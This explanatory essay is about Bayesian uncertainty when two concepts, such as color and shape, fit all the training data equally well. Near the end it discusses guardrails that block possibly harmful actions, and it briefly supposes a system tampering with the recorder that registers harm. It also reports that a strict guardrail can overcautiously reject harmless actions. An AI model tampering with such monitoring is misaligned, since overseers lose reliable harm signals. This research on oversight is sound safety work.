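A prior-data fitted network (PFN) avoids sampling weights for each new dataset. Its developers generate a huge number of artificial datasets from a chosen prior and train the network to read the labeled examples in a dataset and predict the label of a further input. The predictions with the lowest average loss are the exact Bayesian ones. If the prior favored color over shape by 8 to 1, a perfectly trained PFN would assign a probability of 8/9 to "yes" for a red square, expressing the doubt without an ensemble.

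Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, compared PFNs with near-exact sampling. They generated realistic tables of data and labeled them with small random neural networks, which let them sample the posterior directly, using 24 chains for each dataset. Direct sampling was only slightly more accurate than the PFNs.

The remaining errors were mostly on a small share of inputs. PFNs that differed only in their random starting weights and training data kept disagreeing on these inputs. With more training datasets, two PFNs chose different labels less often at first, but the rate then leveled off. For one design, it fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% over the larger training sizes. Hülskamp and colleagues think it plausible that the hardest inputs are those rare under the prior, which contribute little to the average loss.

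Conflict inputs are likely to be among them. During training, the further input comes from the same source as the examples in its dataset. A PFN therefore trains on a red square after seeing no others only when the source produces no red squares among the examples and then produces one as the further input. With 1,000 examples, the probability of this is at most about 0.04%, however common red squares are in the source (own derivation). A PFN could therefore be nearly perfect on average and still give a poor answer for the red square, unless its developers deliberately included such cases in training.

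Hülskamp and colleagues also tested whether averaging could correct the remaining errors. On datasets of the size used in training, ensembles of separately trained PFNs improved the log predictive density, a measure of predictive accuracy, by 1.7% to 3.1%. A variational method improved it by 0.2% to 2.5%, with smaller gains for larger networks, and gave no benefit on larger datasets. This fits the idea that a variational method stays near one solution. But both methods average over disagreement that comes from imperfect training of the PFNs. This disagreement is separate from the doubt about color and shape that each PFN's prediction should already include.

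### Separating an artifact from a concentrated posterior

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare trained networks with near-exact posterior samples on real conflict inputs, such as red 7s. Both sets should use the same architecture, prior and likelihood. Researchers should count how many networks consistently follow each concept across many conflict inputs, because a general disagreement score would also count arbitrary responses to unfamiliar images.

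| Observation | Confidence is an artifact | Posterior is concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Near-exact samples on conflict inputs | Split between the concepts | Nearly all follow one concept |
| Separate training runs on the same inputs | Nearly all follow one concept | Nearly all follow the same concept as the samples |
| Runs with larger starting weights or shorter training | The split may change, while the posterior stays the same | The split may change, while the posterior stays the same |
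| Sampling chains started from each concept | Move back and forth between the concepts | End up mostly in the same concept |

The third row is the same in both columns because varying the training procedure tests only whether ensembles can stand in for the posterior. If changing the starting weights changes the share of runs that follow shape, counting runs is not a reliable way to measure the posterior, whatever the posterior is.

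Sampling chains can also get stuck on the concept they started from. Researchers would then need to estimate each region's total posterior probability instead.

It would help to check the whole procedure on a model with a known answer, such as the two-weight perceptron with color twice as strong as shape. Two features of equal strength would be a poor check, because if the starting weights and the training rule treat both alike, the runs will split evenly by symmetry, even if training approximates the posterior badly everywhere else.

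## Whose measure of simplicity should the prior use?

The prior should measure simplicity in a language close to the vocabulary of the people who labeled the examples, since no measure is right for every learner. A prior that favors short descriptions depends on the language they are written in. Changing the language can turn a preference for color into a tie or a preference for shape, and the red circles and blue squares can't show which language is right. Even perfect sampling from the posterior can't correct a poor choice of language.

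### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to work for any problem. It is defined using a universal computer, which can run any program, and a random program whose bits are chosen by fair coin tosses. The probability of getting a particular K-bit program is 2^(−K). An output's prior probability is the total probability of all the programs that produce it, so outputs with short programs get the most. Mingard and colleagues describe Solomonoff's learner as Bayes' rule with this prior and a likelihood of 1 if a program fits the data and 0 if it doesn't.

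Program lengths depend on the programming language, but any universal language can run programs written in any other if they are preceded by a translator. The translator has a fixed length, so switching languages changes the length of every description by at most a constant. This result, the invariance theorem, is the main reason for regarding this kind of simplicity as objective.

The constant matters little for long descriptions but a great deal for short ones. Suppose the translator in each direction between two languages is 100 bits long, and the shape rule is 5 bits longer than the color rule in the first language (own derivation). Each rule's length can change by up to 100 bits in the second language, so the theorem guarantees only that the shape rule is somewhere between 195 bits shorter and 205 bits longer than the color rule. If the original gap had been 1,000 bits, the shape rule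 would still be at least 800 bits longer. But a gap small enough to leave a learner in doubt is smaller than almost any translator, so the theorem can't guarantee that the same rule stays shorter.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, makes the same point about individual sequences. For a fixed sequence, the difference between its complexities on two universal machines can be "literally anything", depending on which machines one picks. Sterkenburg also explains that choosing a machine is mathematically equivalent to choosing the weights in a Bayesian average over hypotheses, so Solomonoff's construction still requires someone to choose a prior. Musat adds that, for finite data, one could choose the language to match any measure of simplicity.

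Defenders of the approach reply that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) accepts that different versions of the prior converge in a certain sense, but concludes that the approach still doesn't provide a universal prior. According to *The Relativity of Induction* (2020), Bayesian updating eventually overrides any difference caused by the description language. Updating can't do this for confounded concepts, because the examples never change the odds between them.

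Sterkenburg proves a guarantee much like Solomonoff's theorem, but for total surprise instead of squared error. It limits the harm from a bad choice of language. If the language makes the shape rule 10 bits longer than the color rule, and shape is correct, the learner's total surprise is about 10 bits, all of it on the first labeled red square (own derivation).

### Grue and the colored shapes

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that examples alone don't determine which language to describe them in. He invented the word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words give different predictions for emeralds first examined after the date. "Grue" seems more complicated because its definition mentions a date, but a language with "grue" and "bleen"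 (the reverse combination) as basic words would need a date to define "green".

The same trick works for the colored shapes (own derivation). Call an object "matched" if it is a red circle or a blue square, and "mismatched" if it is a red square or a blue circle. A language with words for color and matching but not shape can define a circle as "a red thing if matched, a blue thing if mismatched", and one with words for shape and matching but not color can define a red thing as "a circle if matched, a square if mismatched".

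All the training examples are matched, just as all the known emeralds were examined before the date. The training examples therefore fit the short rule and the long rule equally well in both languages.

### Exact inference over written rules

*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (2007), by the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman with Tenenbaum and colleagues, presents a model that makes the effect of the language easy to calculate. Its hypotheses are written rules such as "red" or "red and circle". A grammar generates them through random choices: whether to add another alternative, whether to add another condition to an alternative, which feature the condition mentions, and which value the feature must have.

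Each extra choice lowers a rule's probability, so short rules get higher probabilities. The grammar averages over all values from 0 to 1 for p, the probability of adding an alternative. A rule with one alternative requires adding one, with probability p, and then stopping, with probability 1 − p. The average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. The same calculation gives 1/6 for having exactly one condition. If the features are color and shape, choosing color has probability 1/2, and so does then choosing red. The prior probability of "red" is therefore 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/144, and the same steps give 1/144 for "circle".

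The posterior odds between "red" and "circle" are therefore even. The mixed rules are longer. If both orders of their conditions count, "red and circle" has prior probability 1/864 and "red or circle" has 1/4,320 (own derivation). If only the shortest ways of writing each rule count, the posterior shares of "red", "circle", "red and circle" and "red or circle" are in the ratio 30 : 30 : 5 : 1. The probability of a yes for a red square is then 31/66, or 47%. The learner easily meets both the label criterion (a top label below 90%) and the rival criterion (a rival with at least 1% of the posterior).

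The next table repeats the calculation with the grue-like languages (own derivation). It changes only the two basic features and keeps the same grammar, examples and Bayes' rule.

| Basic features | Odds, color rule to shape rule | Probability that a red square is a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Color and shape | 1 to 1 | 47% |
| Color and matching | 1,181 to 1 | 86% |
| Shape and matching | 1 to 1,181 | 3% |

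In the second language, the learner still meets the label criterion, but its doubt comes from "red and matched", a short rule in that language that applies only to red circles. Shape hardly contributes, since the shape rule has about 0.07% of the posterior. In the third language, the learner does not meet the label criterion, and it does not meet the rival criterion for the color rule.

Logic alone can't rank these languages, but psychology can show which features people treat as basic. Goodman and colleagues describe two categories whose examples are arranged the same way, except that one arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees. The boundary of the first category is a cutoff on one feature, while the boundary of the second depends on a combination of two features. People learn the first much more easily, and so does the model when its basic features are the unrotated ones.

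### What people do when two rules tie

Goodman and colleagues compared their model with several experiments on people, one of which closely resembles the red-square test. Participants learned to sort nine objects, each with four yes-or-no features, into two categories. The rules "go by the first feature" and "go by the third feature" are equally long, and each sorts seven of the nine objects correctly. With the setting that matched people best, the model gave each of these rules 23.4% of the posterior. It gave 8.6% to a rule that went by the fourth feature, which missorts one more object.

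Participants then sorted seven new objects. On the four that the two tied rules classify differently, people chose the first category between 40% and 56% of the time, and the model predicted 44% to 57%. Where both rules put the object in the first category, people chose it 82% of the time. On the two objects that both rules put in the second category, people still chose the first 20% and 32% of the time. Across all the objects, the model explained 98% of the variation in people's average answers.

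Four of the training objects distinguish the two rules, with two against each, so the concepts aren't quite confounded. The near-even split doesn't show that people are neutral between features such as color and shape, because the experimenters varied which physical feature played which role across participants. If everyone had preferred color, and color had been the first feature for half the participants and the third for the other half, the averages would still have come out even (own derivation).

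A group can also split evenly when its individual members are confident. Goodman and colleagues suggest that each person holds one rule, or a few, sampled from the posterior. On that assumption, the model explained 85% of the variation in how often people gave each complete pattern of answers. A model that used only the average answer for each object, and treated a person's answers as independent, explained 24%.

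Goodman and colleagues ran their own experiment with drawings of amoebas that had seven yes-or-no features. Forty-seven students saw three to six examples of a species and two non-examples, then classified all 128 possible amoebas. When the model gave a probability near 50%, people's answers split about evenly between yes and no. The researchers had fitted two settings of the model to each person's answers, which makes good agreement easier. One student's answers followed a single feature on 97% of the amoebas, even though that rule misclassified one of the five training examples and an equally short rule classified all of them correctly. That student's answers, like those of a single trained network, gave no sign that another rule was at least as good.

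### The number game

The rules so far make no assumption about how someone picked the examples. In Joshua Tenenbaum's number game, which works like the one described earlier, the answer depends on that assumption. *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006) gives the example of 16, 8, 2 and 64, where numbers can go up to 100. Most people think of powers of two, although "even numbers" fits just as well.

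If the game draws its examples at random from the concept, the examples again favor the smaller set. "Powers of two" has six members and "even numbers" has 50, so the four examples favor "powers of two" by almost 5,000 to 1. They favor "powers of two except 32" over "powers of two" by a factor of about 2, and only the prior makes the rule with the exception less probable overall.

If the game instead picks numbers without regard to the concept and then labels them, the odds never change. Murphy considers a learner that makes this assumption and gives equal weight to "powers of two", "even numbers" and "numbers under 100". It gives 88 a 2/3 probability of fitting the concept and 87 a 1/3 probability, and further powers of two don't change either number.

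Random draws from the concept also don't help separate two concepts of the same size when the examples fit both. For example, 16, 32 and 64 fit both "powers of two" and "multiples of 16", which each have six members up to 100. Each example has probability 1/6 under either concept, so the odds between the concepts stay at their prior value (own derivation). The numbers 8 and 48 remain conflict inputs because each belongs to only one of the concepts. For red examples that are also circles, the odds between "red things" and "circles" also stay at their prior value if the toy box contains equal numbers of each.

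For colored shapes, the assumption can even create confidence in a third concept, "red and circle". Suppose a toy box contains equal numbers of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares, and a teacher draws every "yes" example at random from the concept. Red things make up half the box and red circles a quarter, so each red circle drawn doubles the odds of "red and circle" against "red". The earlier prior gave "red", "circle", "red and circle" and "red or circle" weights of 64, 8, 1 and 1 (own derivation).

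| Red circles drawn | Probability that a red square is a yes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 10 | 6% |

The learner starts out fairly confident that the answer is yes, becomes unsure, and ends up confident that it is no. This reasoning is sound if the toy box contains red squares, because a teacher drawing at random from all the red things would probably have picked one by then. If the box never contained any, their absence from the examples is not evidence, and the learner's confidence is a mistake.

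### Pretraining as a change of language

Developers pretrain most practical networks on a large, general dataset, so fine-tuning on a specific task doesn't start from random weights. In Bayesian terms, pretraining changes the prior. If a network already has internal features for birds and for backgrounds, a rule about either one needs only a small adjustment, much as a language with a short word for "circle" makes the shape rule short. Musat mentions a related proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues (2026) to modify Solomonoff's prior so that it favors programs that are short when given access to all existing information.

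In the two-weight perceptron, the gap was 6.6 bits when color was 64 times as strong a signal as shape, and 1.3 bits when it was twice as strong. If pretraining reduced that ratio from 64 to 2, a learner that had been 99% sure of the color rule would be about 70% sure (own derivation). Pretraining could also push the two signals further apart, for example if the general dataset made one feature more prominent.

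In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested whether pretrained networks select the examples whose labels resolve an ambiguity. They illustrate the ambiguity with a version of the running example that swaps the combinations, so a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles has to label a blue square. They fine-tuned a network on a small set of labeled examples, then used active learning to add labels for the examples it was least confident about.

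One dataset had photographs of land birds and water birds, with 95% of the training birds on the matching background. The pretrained networks selected birds on the wrong background for labeling far more often than random selection would. They needed a fifth as many labels to reach the final accuracy of random selection, and their own final accuracy was 11 points higher overall and 25 points higher on birds with mismatched backgrounds. The savings were smaller on three other datasets, where random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels. Networks of the same design without pretraining gained nothing from selecting examples this way, and sometimes did worse.

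Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the relevant features easier to read off with a linear classifier. They trained such classifiers to identify both the bird and the background from a network's internal features. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 40% with pretraining and 31% without, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible answers. The difference supports their explanation, but 40% accuracy is too low to show that the pretrained network already has a clear, separate representation of each concept.

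The explanation would also account for how a single network, with no averaging, could flag the ambiguity. In the two-feature regression, the MAP output for a red square was 0.98 when color was ten times as strong as shape, and exactly 0, the most uncertain value, when they were equally strong. A network that uses both cues about equally gives an uncertain output when they conflict. This may be why the pretrained networks asked about mismatched birds, even though Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues warn of classifiers too confident about such birds to ask.

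The experiment has two important limits as a test of confounded concepts. First, the cues in the training images were only 90% to 95% correlated. At 95%, a random sample of 40 bird photographs would include about two with the wrong background, and only 13% of such samples would include none (own derivation). The networks may therefore have been trained on some evidence against the background rule before the first query. The advantage over random selection grew as the correlation rose from 50% to 95%, which is encouraging, but the trend may not continue to 100%.

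Second, picking the least confident examples depends only on how they rank by confidence. If a network gave its answer for a mismatched bird a probability of 97% and its answers for ordinary birds 99.9%, this method would pick the mismatched bird to ask about first. The network would still not meet the label criterion, and without the picking step, it would label the bird without flagging it. The results show that pretraining improves the ranking of inputs by uncertainty, but not that it makes a network uncertain enough to flag an ambiguous input.

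The failures also fit the idea of a language. With networks pretrained on everyday photographs, choosing examples by confidence did no better than random selection on tissue samples and satellite images, and sometimes did worse. Those photographs probably taught the networks few features that matter for tumors or land use. On wildlife photographs, two networks pretrained on a larger collection beat random selection, but one pretrained on a smaller collection did not.

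*Plex* (2022) later also found that large pretrained models are better at choosing examples to label. Selecting the images whose two most probable labels were closest in probability took 20% to 30% fewer labeled images than random selection to reach the same accuracy. The test used ordinary image collections without confounded concepts, so it supports the general benefit of pretraining but not the specific claim about ambiguity.

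### Does simplicity track what people mean?

Even in a language that makes human concepts short, the shortest rule may not be the one people intended. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to infer an irrational agent's goals from its behavior. Behavior depends on both the agent's goals and how well it pursues them, and many combinations of the two predict the same actions.

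Suppose Ana means to save money but keeps buying shoes (my own sketch of the argument). An observer could explain this by saying that she wants to save but has poor self-control, that she wants to do exactly what she does and pursues it perfectly, or that she wants the reverse of everything she does and fails every time. All three explanations predict the same purchases, so the observer can't tell them apart however long they watch her.

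The first explanation is at most slightly simpler than the second. Any complete explanation is enough to work out Ana's behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behavior. The second explanation is that description plus a short statement that she wants whatever she does, so it is within a fixed number of bits of the shortest possible explanation. The first may be much longer.

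Studying a million people wouldn't favor the first explanation over the second. Poor self-control is common, so a learner could describe it once and reuse the description, but the same shortcut shortens the description of people's behavior, which helps the second explanation equally. A language with a very short expression for poor self-control could put the first explanation slightly ahead. The assumption about what people are like would then come from the language, because it can't be inferred from the purchases.

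Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, question the link between simplicity and accuracy more generally. Their target is a popular explanation of why large networks do well on new data even when they fit their training data perfectly: among all the functions that fit, the networks prefer simple ones. (The work on simplicity bias by Mingard and colleagues is one of their examples.)

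Older theory connects accuracy to a kind of simplicity that belongs to a whole class of functions. If a class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, a function from it that does well on the training data will probably do about as well on new data of the same kind. A small class gets this guarantee even if every function in it is complicated. Conversely, sine waves that differ only in frequency have a single adjustable number but can fit arbitrarily large sets of labels.

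Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function, and they think a robust one is unlikely because that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function. Guarantees exist for networks that compress well, but they are useful only if the functions that fit the data are also short under the chosen prior. They think calling a network's preference "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like an established principle. They count the choice of language as part of that assumption.

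This criticism is about whether the network bias described earlier should be trusted, not whether it was measured correctly. Even the missing theorem might not help with confounded concepts. Guarantees of this type usually assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, and on inputs from that source the color rule and the shape rule are equally accurate.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify the preference for simplicity. First, the world might be simple, though they find this too sweeping to explain much. Second, people might collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns for a network to find. Third, the preference might suit only some subjects. For example, another group found that networks with ReLU units are nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data.

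The second and third suggestions point toward evidence about the labelers. If the same people had labeled 20 earlier collections of toys, 15 by shape and 5 by color, a learner could start with odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of shape (own derivation). Those odds would come from what these people meant in the past and would not depend on the length of the word for "circle".

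## When should a small remaining doubt count as a warning?

A small remaining doubt should count as a warning when ignoring it has a higher expected loss than asking about it. Suppose the shape rule is 10 bits longer than the color rule, so it has 1/1,025 of the posterior. The learner must label a red square and can ask someone who always knows the right answer. Asking has a loss of c, and following the wrong concept has a loss of L.

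If the learner follows color without asking, its expected loss is L/1,025, so asking is better whenever L is more than 1,025 times c, the ratio given earlier (own derivation). Suppose an answer costs 10 cents. If a mistake misplaces a one-dollar toy, the expected loss is about a tenth of a cent, so the learner shouldn't ask. If the red squares are markings on chemical drums and a mistake costs $1,000, the expected loss is 98 cents, so the learner should ask.

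A fixed entropy threshold can't separate these cases, because the label entropy is 0.011 bits in both. A learner that asks only when the entropy exceeds 0.1 bits wouldn't ask about the drums unless the shape rule's share rose to about 1.3%. With a threshold of 0.01 bits, it would ask about both the drums and the toy.

One answer can also settle many later cases. If 2,000 red squares are still to come and the learner gets no other feedback, asking is worthwhile even if each mistake is only about half as bad as having to ask (own derivation).

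Unreliable answers change the calculation more. Suppose the person gives the wrong label 1% of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A "no" then raises the probability of the shape rule to only about 9%, so the learner would still label the square yes. Asking only once is useless however large L is, because neither answer would change the decision. Asking again after a "no" helps, because two independent "no" answers make the shape rule the more probable one. This plan is worthwhile when L is more than about 1,180 times c (own derivation).

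### Acting only when the probable hypotheses agree

These calculations require an estimate of L. Another approach is to act only when all sufficiently probable hypotheses agree. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a committee whose members have different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, but the committee's highest risk estimate is always at least as high as the correct one. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the rule applies only to those with enough posterior probability.

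Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply this idea to a program that learns to act like a human demonstrator. The program ranks its models of the demonstrator from most to least probable. The nth model belongs to the top set if

posterior weight of model n ≥ α × (total posterior weight of models 1 to n)

where α is a threshold between 0 and 1. The program then takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. These minimums can add up to less than 1, and the program uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives 60% and 40%, the program takes the first action 60% of the time, takes the second 30% of the time, and asks 10% of the time.

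For the red square, the color rule gives "no" zero probability and the shape rule gives "yes" zero probability, so the program always asks if both rules are in the top set. A shape rule with 1/1,025 of the posterior is in the set when α is 1/2,000. If α is 1/500, the rule is left out and the program labels the square "yes" without asking.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is 1/1,025 and α is a hundred times smaller, that probability is at least 99%. This is because data seldom count heavily against the true model, whose posterior weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its prior weight.

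They also prove that the program asks less and less often. The expected sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities, over all time, is at most

(number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

With two actions and the values above, this limit is about 5 × 10¹⁹ (own derivation). It is extremely loose, since one question is enough if the color and shape rules are the only candidates and the answers are reliable. It also grows quickly with the true model's complexity, by a factor of about a trillion if the model is 10 bits longer and α shrinks in proportion to w. Another theorem shows that, while the true model stays in the top set, events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely when the program takes over.

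In a toy example, the program did much better than the limit suggests. It chose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the human agent. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. Clients made requests in about three eighths of the steps, so roughly 4% of requests led it to ask (own derivation). But ordinary requests kept providing evidence that distinguished the models, whereas red circles and blue squares never do.

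All these results assume that the true model is among the candidates and that α is below that model's prior weight, w. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they have no general method for estimating w. They suggest starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every choice, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. For confounded concepts, this would eliminate many rules that fit neither color nor shape, but it would leave the odds between color and shape unchanged.

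### Blocking actions that might cause harm

Bengio and colleagues use the same top set in a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions. The guardrail rejects an action if any theory in the set puts the probability of harm above a limit. They prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate in the set is never below the true probability of harm.

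They also present a simpler rule for data drawn independently from one source. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its estimated probability of harm, then uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. With enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

The simpler rule can fail for confounded concepts. Suppose the color theory has 1,024/1,025 of the posterior and gives an action a 1% chance of harm, while the shape theory has 1/1,025 and gives it a 100% chance (own derivation). Multiplying each theory's posterior by its chance of harm gives about 0.01 for color and 0.001 for shape, so the rule selects the color theory and reports a risk of 1%. If the shape theory is correct, the actual risk is 100%, and more data of the same kind won't correct the estimate. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that any two theories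 predict different distributions of observations. The guarantee for the top set doesn't need this assumption.

Bengio and colleagues describe a confounded pair of theories about a harm signal. Under the first, the signal turns on when harm occurs, and under the second, it turns on when the recording system registers harm. The theories make the same predictions as long as the recorder works, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. If a system tampered with the recorder, it would create the first input on which the theories disagree. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to be in the top set, and the system could avoid tampering even the first time, provided tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

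Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small decision problem. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and a hidden list of ten binary values determined the average rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the episode. With α near 1, the top-set guardrail rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With values in between, it performed much like a guardrail based on the model average.

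The hidden list had 1,024 equally likely values, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000 (own derivation). A threshold low enough for the guarantee can therefore stop the agent from doing much. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories that fit all the data may still treat harmless actions as harmful.

### Too many rivals to ask about

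A low threshold lets in many irrelevant rivals along with the important one. At most 1/α hypotheses can each have a share of at least α, so a threshold of 1% allows up to 100 and one of 1/1,025 allows up to 1,025. The top set has the same limit, because the nth most probable hypothesis has at most 1/n of the total weight of the first n (own derivation).

A description-length prior could come close to this limit, since each extra bit halves a rule's weight but can double the number of rules. Many of these rules might just add a pointless exception to the color rule, such as "yes to red things, except when the wind is from the north". Suppose 100 such rules qualify, and each makes an exception for an independently chosen 1% of ordinary inputs. Then 63% of ordinary inputs would fall under at least one exception (own derivation), so the learner would at first ask about most of what it sees.

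A system that asks about every small doubt could exhaust its programmers' patience before it reaches an important question. In an old warning about machines that learn human values, the system might spend one week asking whether the wind matters and another asking about the height of the ground. Its programmers might give up on it before it asks whether the human-shaped figures need to have brains.

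Ranking questions by expected loss would put the important one first. The table uses invented numbers and gives losses as multiples of the loss from asking one question (own derivation).

| Feature in question | Rival's share of the posterior | Loss if the rival is right | Expected loss without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 2% | 5 | 0.1 |
| Elevation | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Brains | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

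A system that started with the most probable rival would ask about the wind first, while one that compared expected losses would ask only about brains.

But a system that is still learning what people value can't look up the losses. If it uses the loss each rival concept implies, a rival with a billionth of the posterior could top the list by implying a loss of a trillion. If it uses the loss the leading concept implies, and that concept ignores brains, the question might never seem important. Someone has to supply information about the stakes separately. A prior based on features people care about would also help, because it would make the wind rules less probable from the start.

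### Searching for rivals directly

Another way to find the important rival is to train a second predictor that fits the same labels but disagrees with the first elsewhere. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced a method of this kind called D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training). They train one network in the usual way, then train a second to minimize its errors on the labeled images plus a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabeled images. For yes-or-no labels, the penalty on each unlabeled image is

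−log[p₁(yes) × p₂(no) + p₁(no) × p₂(yes)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. If both give a red square a 99% probability of yes, the penalty is 3.9. If the second gives it a 99% probability of no, the penalty is 0.02 (own derivation, with natural logarithms).

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in an idealized version of the colored-shapes problem, where color and shape each predict every training label, the first network follows color, and the unlabeled data contain the missing combinations equally often. Minimizing the total then makes the second network follow shape exactly.

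They also tested D-BAT on images in which a simple cue and a more complex one were completely confounded. The test labels followed the complex cue, and they reported results for the better of the two networks, chosen by validation accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabeled images like the test images | D-BAT, unlabeled images from other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
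| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

(The last result for colored digits comes from a version with only five digits, on which ordinary training scored 27.1%.)

DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains several outputs, or heads, on top of one shared network. It minimizes the sum of three terms: the heads' errors on the labeled data, the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on unlabeled data, and a penalty if a head's mix of predicted labels differs from the expected mix. Minimizing mutual information makes the heads' predictions statistically independent. The researchers chose independence rather than disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer could still rely on the same feature. To choose between the heads, DivDis requests labels for the inputs where they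 disagree most.

On a version of the bird photographs in which every training bird had the matching background, DivDis with two heads and 16 requested labels reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, and choosing the better of two ordinary networks by the same labeling procedure raised this only to 36.0%. Apparently neither ordinary network based its predictions on the bird, so there was no good network to choose with the extra labels.

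Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that both methods depend heavily on the unlabeled data. D-BAT worked best when the two cues conflicted in every unlabeled image, because it penalizes agreement on all of them. DivDis worked best when the cues conflicted in half the images, because it rewards independent predictions, and independent yes-or-no predictions agree half the time. Away from these proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. If the cues never conflict in the unlabeled images, neither method can separate them. Using the second-best network design or pretraining method lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and searching for more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement.

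Recent work has refined the search for predictors that disagree and applied it to other problems. Unlike D-BAT, the ACE method of Daniels and colleagues doesn't penalize agreement on every unlabeled input. Other work concerns the formula that training maximizes. Small changes to a predictor's weights usually leave the number of disagreements unchanged, so training can't maximize that number directly and uses a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that two existing substitutes can reach their optimum without maximizing the intended measure, which is disagreement on new data minus disagreement on the original data. They note that D-BAT's substitute also lacks a formal guarantee. Their own substitute has one, and training with it reached a larger value of the measure in almost 80% of their comparisons.

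Other successors use disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) gives several heads different biases and treats unlabeled examples as outliers when the heads disagree on them. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to label clean images correctly and to disagree on blurred ones. Heads trained this way would disagree on a blurred red circle, even though the color rule and the shape rule both label it yes.

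### Why disagreement is not a probability

A Bayesian learner weights the shape rule by its posterior probability, whereas D-BAT and DivDis give it a full predictor as soon as they find it. If one predictor follows color and the other follows shape, their average prediction for the red square is 50%, regardless of the complexity gap between the rules. The posterior probability of a no would be 50% with no gap, about 0.1% with a gap of 10 bits and about 10⁻⁶⁰ with a gap of 200 bits (own derivation). *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes a related limitation, that pairwise disagreement counts all disagreements equally, whether or not they improve the ensemble.

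Simplicity still affects which rival these methods find, because the second predictor is also a trained network. Pagliardini and colleagues describe the goal as finding a good hypothesis among the simplest few. But they warn that if the unlabeled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second network can use that difference instead of learning a new feature. It could follow color on the training images and reverse its answers on the unlabeled ones. The two networks would then disagree about every unlabeled image, even though neither had learned the shape rule.

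Disagreement can therefore identify a possible question, but deciding whether to ask it also depends on the rival's posterior probability and how bad a mistake would be. If the rival is 200 bits behind, a mistake would have to be about 10⁶⁰ times as bad as asking the question to justify asking it.
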